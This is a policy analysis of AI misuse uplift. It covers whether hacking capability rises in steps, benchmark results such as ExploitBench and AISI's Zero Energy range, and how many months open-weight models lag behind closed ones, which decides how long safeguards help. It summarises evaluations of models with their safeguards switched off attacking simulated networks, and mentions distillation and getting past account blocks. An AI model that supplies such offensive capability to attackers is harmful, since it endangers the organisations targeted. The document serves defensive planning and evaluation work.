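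I think distillation has saved open developers time and money, especially on small models, where reinforcement learning alone works poorly. It probably explains less of what the largest open models can do. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and publishing both results. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to.

Closed developers can block fraudulent accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but this gives them only limited control over small undefended models. A developer who loses access to Claude can download a large open model, such as R1 or one of its successors, and use it as the teacher without risk of being cut off. Blocking accounts and hiding reasoning would hold open models back if copying from Claude or GPT-5.5 were essential.

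## Whether misuse uplift rises in steps or smoothly

An undefended model that is weaker than the best defended one may give an attacker most of the same help or hardly any of it, depending on how uplift rises with ability. Suppose the undefended model scores 60 on an ability scale and the defended one scores 80. Without its safeguards, the defended model would raise an attacker's chance of success by 30 percentage points. If uplift rises evenly from a score of 20 upwards, the undefended model already supplies 20 of those points, and safeguards on the better model prevent the other 10. If all the uplift arrives at a score of 70, the undefended model supplies none of it and the safeguards prevent all 30.

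The step makes the safeguard three times as valuable, but only until an undefended model scores 70. After that the safeguard prevents nothing, whereas on the smooth curve it would still prevent 5 points. A step also gives less warning, because tests of models below the step show no uplift.

Companies' safety rules sort models into levels. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, for example, it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human intervention. Such rules need cutoffs even if harm rises smoothly, so the cutoffs are not evidence that it rises in steps.

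### The debate over sudden gains

Researchers have argued about jumps in ability since Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that extending the steady trends in small models would not have predicted such an ability. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain scale, then improved quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples of emergent abilities.

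In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time passes about 3% of the questions. At 80% per digit it passes 33%, and at 95% it passes 77%. The pass rate seems to jump even though accuracy per digit improves steadily.

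Some jumps in performance still appear when the measure is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on exam-style questions at several points during training. They recorded both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Both measures began to improve only when the model's loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

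The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result for factual knowledge. Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. How much the models learned about the biographies changed sharply at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture, even on a continuous measure. If models learn rare technical facts in the same way, a small model could know almost nothing about a subject that a somewhat larger one knows fairly well.

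Other researchers doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes them to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). Krakauer and colleagues, whom the survey also discusses, argue that performance curves can't show whether an ability is emergent, because that depends on what happens inside the network. They may be right, but the risk of misuse depends only on what the model can do.

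Some of the jumps were artefacts of scoring, and others were probably real. Showing that a jump is an artefact offers only limited reassurance about misuse, because an all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of harm. For example, an attacker who has only part of a working exploit does not gain partial control of a computer. Continuous measures are still useful because they can show that a jump is coming.

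### Twenty steps in a row

The arithmetic of the five digits applies to any task with several steps. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, then

probability of success = pⁿ.

The table shows this calculation for 20 steps. It also shows the results if the attacker can try each step twice, can repeat the whole task ten times, or is an expert who always completes 15 of the steps and relies on the model for the other five.

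| Model's success per step | One attempt, no help | Two tries at each step | Ten attempts at the whole task | Expert does 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 44.2% | 10.9% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 95.1% |

Without help, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes the whole task 71 times as often as one that gets 80% right. When an expert does most of the work, the ratio falls to just under three. Allowing a second try at each step narrows the gap further. Repeating the whole task instead shifts the jump towards weaker models, so most of the gain comes between 80% and 90%, and models above 90% add little.

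Suppose the best undefended model completes 90% of steps and a new defended model completes 95%. A working safeguard on the new model prevents two-thirds of the successes that model would have brought someone who makes a single attempt without help, but less than a quarter of those it would have brought the expert.

Retries help only if the attacker can see which step failed and the next try differs from the last. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' crash tests, one small model kept repeating its mistake. The attacker also needs the resources to retry, which is usually the case in software but often not in a laboratory.

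Real tasks fit this model only roughly. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ranked software tasks by how long they take people and found the length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that if every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, a model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third that long. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks had to be a quarter to a sixth as long, so success falls more gradually with length than a constant risk would predict.

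One explanation is that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, a view Ord came to accept in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks also makes the average success rate fall gradually, even when the risk within each task is constant. Results from many different tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can.

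### How far each model gets with an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is the best public evidence on where models fail, because it records each stage of an attack. It gave nine models three attempts at each of 41 old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and counted the flaws on which a model reached each stage at least once. The sandbox in the table is a barrier that confines a web page's code to its own part of memory.

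| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

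(Adding runs in which the software prompted the model to keep going brings Mythos Preview's last figure to 21.)

By the first measure all six models are nearly equal, and by the last only one of them succeeds at all. Cheng and colleagues call the escape from the sandbox a "capability cliff". Most of the failures occur at one or two stages, unlike in a task with 20 equally hard steps. Mythos Preview had some control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, and it got out on 21 of them and failed on 14. Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary on the 21, but this is true by definition because those are the flaws where it got out.

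The prompts to keep going are a crude stand-in for a human supervisor. They raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but the number on which it escaped fell from two to one. Prompting a model to continue does not get it past a stage it cannot do. A person who could do that stage would get much more out of GPT-5.5 than the last column suggests.

Kimi K3, the open model from July 2026, also stopped short of the last stage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it earned 32% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 therefore earned a bit less than half as many points as the leaders, but it completed 0 of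 41 attacks while they averaged 20. Completed attacks are the more relevant measure for a novice who needs a finished exploit, while the points score is closer to what Kimi K3 offers an expert who can finish the job.

The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks, of 10 |
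|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The leading models got less than twice as far as Kimi K3 on average but finished six or seven times as often. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing one attempt in ten would imply that Kimi K3 had about a 93% chance of completing each step, while a model that finished seven in ten would have a 99% chance. These figures are rough, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

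Later results suggest a steep rise rather than a sudden jump. GLM-5.3 got full marks on seven of the 41 flaws in the Japanese run, which puts it between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. The apparent jump in exploits was partly due to the models that existed in May being far apart in ability.

Cheng and colleagues also found much steadier growth in how much Claude models could steal in simulation from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The amount stolen had grown exponentially across earlier releases, and it doubled every 0.7 months among models since Claude Opus 4.5. This growth is smooth only on a logarithmic scale, and the test had just 12 contracts. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to break into all of them. Even so, the same company's models seem to have improved suddenly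 on one hacking test and steadily on another.

### The "step change" of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, following many of the practices that defenders recommend. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that the builders left open on purpose. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

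GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes what AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but a pass-or-fail test on a single network will nearly always produce a step like this. Models well below what the network requires fail every time, and models well above it succeed every time. AISI also tested only three models, so the rate may have risen gradually across models of intermediate capability that it didn't test. The time and money needed to succeed kept falling after the success rate had reached 100%. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median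 of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on other tasks. The table combines AISI's figures with Irregular's, which come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks, evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Narrow tasks, attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
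| Narrow tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| The hardest of those challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

Compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra was no better, somewhat better, more than twice as good or incomparably better, depending on the row. The multi-step formula explains some of this variation. On a 21-step task, for instance, a model with a 94% chance of completing each step finishes 27% of the time, and one with a 97.5% chance finishes 59% of the time. AISI saw a related pattern in July, when an open-weight model trailed closed ones by about four months on narrow tasks and seven on long ones.

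Each of the 226 real systems may become vulnerable in a single step, but the steps come at different levels of model ability, so the total number of vulnerable systems rises gradually. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a threshold score above which any model can break in, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 50 to 90. Each company goes from safe to exposed in a single step, but the number of exposed companies rises by 25 for each point that attackers' models gain in that range.

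The NCSC's assessment was more cautious than its headline. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

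That caution is reasonable because Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. However, Zorz notes that a human guiding the model might have done better still, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. "Step change" is therefore a fair description of what these models can do alone against one network, but it may not describe what a skilled criminal gained between the summer and December.

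### Shapes in the other cases

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each extra billion parameters added less to a model's persuasiveness than the one before. The only sign of a step was among the very smallest models.

The abuse imagery case shows that a threshold existed, but not how sharply uplift rose on the way to it. The rise looks like one big step because a single release, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was enough for committed offenders. However, that release changed both who could get an image generator and what one could produce, and the record includes no slightly weaker earlier open model for comparison.

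The biology trials are too few and too small to show whether uplift rises in steps or smoothly. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a larger share of novices with AI than without it reached nearly every intermediate step, but no larger share finished the whole task. A long chain of steps would produce that pattern, but it could also be due to chance.

Whether uplift rises in a step depends on the attacker, the number of targets and the measure used, as well as on the model. Uplift rises much more steeply for a novice who needs the model to do everything than for an expert who needs help with a few stages. An older NCSC assessment rated AI's help separately by attacker and by stage. For moving through a network after breaking in, it expected minimal uplift for more capable attackers and none for the least skilled, but it expected uplift for all of them in stealing data. The curve is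 also sharper for a single target than for a thousand. Scores that credit partial progress rise well before the number of completed attacks does.

To judge whether an older open model makes a safeguard pointless, a developer should therefore decide which attackers the safeguard is meant to stop and which targets it is meant to protect. The safeguard may prevent a lot of misuse by novices attacking well-defended systems, even if the developer's model is only slightly more capable than open ones. Experts, and novices attacking neglected systems, can probably already get most of the same help from the older model.

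### A study that could settle it for hacking

Hacking is the easiest field in which to measure the uplift curve, because software can check the results and repeated runs are fairly cheap. A developer could take eight versions of one model, saved at intervals during its training, and remove their refusals. Ability would rise in small amounts from one version to the next, and differences between companies would not affect the comparison. Each version would attack each of 30 simulated networks, ranging from neglected to hardened, ten times with the same harness and budget. The developer would record every stage reached as well as every complete takeover.

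That makes 2,400 runs, which is realistic given that Lee and Brumley carried out 2,337 for ExploitBench. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, they would cost about $400,000. Repeating runs on each network would show whether it goes from safe to exposed over a narrow range of ability, and testing many networks would show whether the total rises evenly.

In a second part of the study, researchers would randomly assign novices and experts to work without AI or with a weak, middling or strongest version of the model. If uplift comes in a step for novices, the middling version should help them little more than the weak one does. If uplift rises smoothly for experts, the middling version should give them a good part of the help that the strongest does. The middling version represents the older open model, and the additional uplift from the strongest version is what a safeguard could prevent.

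## How long a defended model stays ahead of open ones

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model. The two models scored about the same on a general index of AI ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Other estimates from the same year put the lag between closed and open models at up to ten months. This lag largely determines how long safeguards on closed models can keep a capability away from attackers.

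### How to measure the lag

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175.

The lag keeps growing until a better open model arrives. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although nothing about it had changed. Averaging the lag over every day therefore gives a longer estimate than measuring it only on release days.

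Release-day figures also understate how long attackers waited for most levels of ability. Suppose closed models score 50 in January, 60 in April and 70 in July, while the best open model stays at 45 until September, when a new one scores 70. The release-day lag is two months, but an attacker who needed a model scoring 60 waited five months, and one who needed a 50 waited eight. The exclusive window for a misuse is the wait for the score it requires, so it is often longer than the release-day lag.

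The LessWrong essay *how far behind are open models* directly measures how long open models take to match closed ones. On most benchmarks, it sets a threshold every five percentage points and counts the time from when a closed model first passes each threshold to when an open model does. Kimi K2.5 ended one wait of about ten months, even though it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

### General estimates

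In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot and disappeared for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better, so the open model needed to come out ahead in only 5% of comparisons on resampled data. This rule is generous, because a model that wins 5% of them is probably the weaker one. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, and that figure is better for judging safeguards.

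Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. The calculation changed from an average over levels of ability to an average over days, so the half-month difference is not good evidence that open models were falling behind.

CAISI reached a similar result for a single model. It combined tests of software, science, mathematics and hacking using item response theory, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. By this measure, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

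### What the scores hide

Nearly all of these estimates measure from the date a closed model becomes public, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, the public waited 114 days for Claude Fable 5. A model that only its developer can use is defended, so a defended model can stay ahead of open ones for months longer than the published lag.

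Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks. The LessWrong essay compared nine of these with eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. The authors suspect that the gap in real work is larger still, because large closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

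The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and some of these companies run the models badly. Closed developers have also had some access to two of the supposedly private tests, which would help their models reach high scores earlier.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test can matter. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

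| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| Competition maths (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 appears to have no lag on the science and maths tests. Tuning may explain some of this, but these tests are also too easy to separate the models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would put it no more than two months behind. On PortBench, however, CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

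### The AI Security Institute's study of hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public measurement of this gap for a particular misuse. AISI tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks.

The short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws, reverse engineering and breaking cryptography. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. On the 32-step network, The Last Ones, each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

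| Open model | Level with, on short tasks | Level with, on the 32-step network | Cost of one network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | about $1.19 |

The same run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the short tasks held at all four levels of difficulty. On the network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

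AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. However, AISI did little to improve the open models' performance, and an attacker who tuned the harness might get more from them.

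Other measurements of hacking broadly agree. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had a combined hacking score of 160 from Epoch AI, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for seven weeks. At release, GLM-5.3 was a little under six months behind GPT-5.4.

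### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Waits for each threshold | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 at release | 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
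| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, at release | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, on the day of the estimate | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, at release | 2 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests, different rules for what counts as catching up, and different end dates for measuring the lag. The shortest, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the lag on release day for one very strong model. The longest come from private tests and from measuring how long open models took to reach individual thresholds. To estimate how long safeguards will matter, a developer should use a test of the specific misuse, preferably a private one, and measure how long open models took to pass each level.

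Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's hacking results suggest that it is. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported, based on outside data, that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and say that open models catch up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, it took 4.8 months if the era began with Claude Opus 4.5, or six months if it began with GPT-5.2.

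The halving depends on which model one starts from, since six months is more than half of 8.5. Three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks, are also too few to establish a law. The LessWrong essay found the opposite trend, with the lag smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and growing since. Planning around the recent measurements seems safer than extending either trend.

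### From the frontier to a home computer

For someone whose computer cannot run a large open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag is the time between the first closed model at a given capability level and the first small open model to match it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this lag was a year or less.

Epoch AI's data from May 2026 allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba hosts and which has 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 145 on Epoch AI's general index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142, and OpenAI's o3, from that April, scores 147. The small model was therefore 10 to 12 months behind. (At half a byte per parameter, a model of this size takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a high-end consumer card, though compression may cost it some ability.)

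The lag can be much shorter for a single skill. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test of how well models find software flaws, Qwen 3.8 27B did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model released in June 2026. For misuse that depends on specialist knowledge, the lag may be longer than a year, because small models can store fewer rare facts.

### The falling price

The price of a given level of ability also falls after open models reach it. AISI compared prices for open models and the closed models they had caught up with, on tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and four months later GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about 2.5 times less. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and five months later DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

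These two comparisons are too different to give a yearly rate. They also use advertised prices and leave out the tasks on which the open models were unreliable. But they show that an attacker who has to wait for an open model may pay much less than the closed one would have cost. One network run with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### A capability first reached in December 2026

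Suppose a closed, defended model first reaches the threshold for some misuse on 1 December 2026, and no undefended model has reached it yet. The exclusive window closes when an undefended model that the attacker can run reaches it too. Different lags give different dates:

| Attacker | Lag | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Can rent servers, if open models keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's pace | 64 days | 3 February 2027 |
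| Can rent servers, with AISI's lag for hacking | 4–7 months | April to July 2027 |
| Can rent servers, with the lag on private tests | 8–10 months | August to October 2027 |
| Has only a home computer | up to 12 months | by December 2027 |

The best-supported estimate is that open models will match the newest closed ones at hacking between April and July 2027. A lag of 143 days (4.7 months), the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, would also give a date in that range. To catch up as early as February, the next leading open model would have to match the closed ones at hacking as quickly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on a general index.

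No equivalent study exists for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. Kimi K3 appeared about three months after GPT-5.5 and roughly matched it on most of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the best closed models were still far ahead on rare expert knowledge. A defended model's lead could therefore be short for ordinary laboratory questions and long for the work of a leading specialist.

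If small open models take the full 12 months to catch up, the home computer window lasts five to eight months longer than the server window under AISI's figures. But a long run of a large open model on rented servers costs $46, so the extra months help only against people who cannot rent servers, do not know how, or are afraid of leaving a record.

These dates apply to safeguards on the closed model that reached the capability first. Safeguards on a tamper-resistant open model protect for less time, from its release until another developer releases an undefended model that is just as good. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese and American open models are about three months apart. The gap is shorter among Chinese developers. Moonshot and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at intervals of roughly four to ten weeks. A safeguard on one of these models would probably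 have given weeks of protection, unless the other company had added one too.

Where uplift rises smoothly with capability, safeguards still prevent some of it after the window closes. Epoch AI measured the closed models' average lead in early 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Using the time to prepare

Helen Toner argued in 2025 that society should use "adaptation buffers", such as the months before open models catch up, to make a capability less harmful before it is widely available. AISI makes the same argument about hacking capabilities. It says the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare, and it repeats the advice of Britain's NCSC to meet basic security standards and adopt defences that use AI. Anthropic says that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders such a head start, as Fasano and colleagues describe.

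By this argument, safeguards are useful even if every capability eventually spreads, but only if somebody uses the extra time to prepare. Otherwise, a safeguard that delays an attack by six months doesn't prevent it or make it less harmful.

The main objection is that some defences take longer to put in place than the lead lasts. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, took the opposite view, that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called that overstated, and he is right that somebody has to install the system first.

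The objection is more serious for defences that take longer to put in place. Firefox and Chrome update every week, so a window of four to seven months allows 17 to 30 rounds of repairs, though Ament and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit a published fix before it reaches users. Legal duties take much longer. The American law that requires platforms to remove intimate images passed in May 2025, and the duty took effect a year later, which is longer than the whole hacking window even without the time it took to write the law. Replacing old hospital equipment or adding screening to every supplier of synthetic DNA could easily take longer still.

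Even fast defences depend on people, and Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the wave of disclosures in October 2026 had strained those who respond to cyberattacks. He reads this as a sign that the system is working, and he expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If so, defenders will still be fixing the flaws from one window when the next begins.

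Slow defences have to start before a capability appears. Governments can base these defences on forecasts, or choose measures that help against many capabilities at once, such as better backups and faster updates. The months after a model reaches the threshold are still useful, and are best spent on work that needs the model itself, such as using it to search important software for flaws.

### What would lengthen or shorten the window

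A new way of training models could lengthen a defended model's lead over open ones. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the gap reopens at the start of each training era because one laboratory makes a discovery that the others need time to work out. AISI cautions that the lag it reports does not predict how soon open models will repeat the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Slower releases by closed developers could lengthen or shorten the time defenders have before open models catch up. Axios reported in August 2026 that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. If a company finishes a model and gives it only to defenders before releasing it publicly, defenders gain time, even though the published lag between closed and open models shrinks because it is measured from the public release. Rivals also cannot query the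 model to distil it during that period. If the company instead slows its research and open developers do not, open models get closer to the frontier and defenders have less time with later models.

Open developers have the most direct control over how long a defended model stays ahead. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, and it could have waited longer. But a delay by one company extends that lead only until a competitor publishes an equally capable model, and governments have so far done little to coordinate such delays. The Next Web reported in 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models did not cover open ones.

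Better harnesses and further training can also shorten the window, and stronger defences can lengthen or reopen it. If a company's improved defences raise the ability an attacker needs by as much as open models gain in six months, the company gets about six more months.
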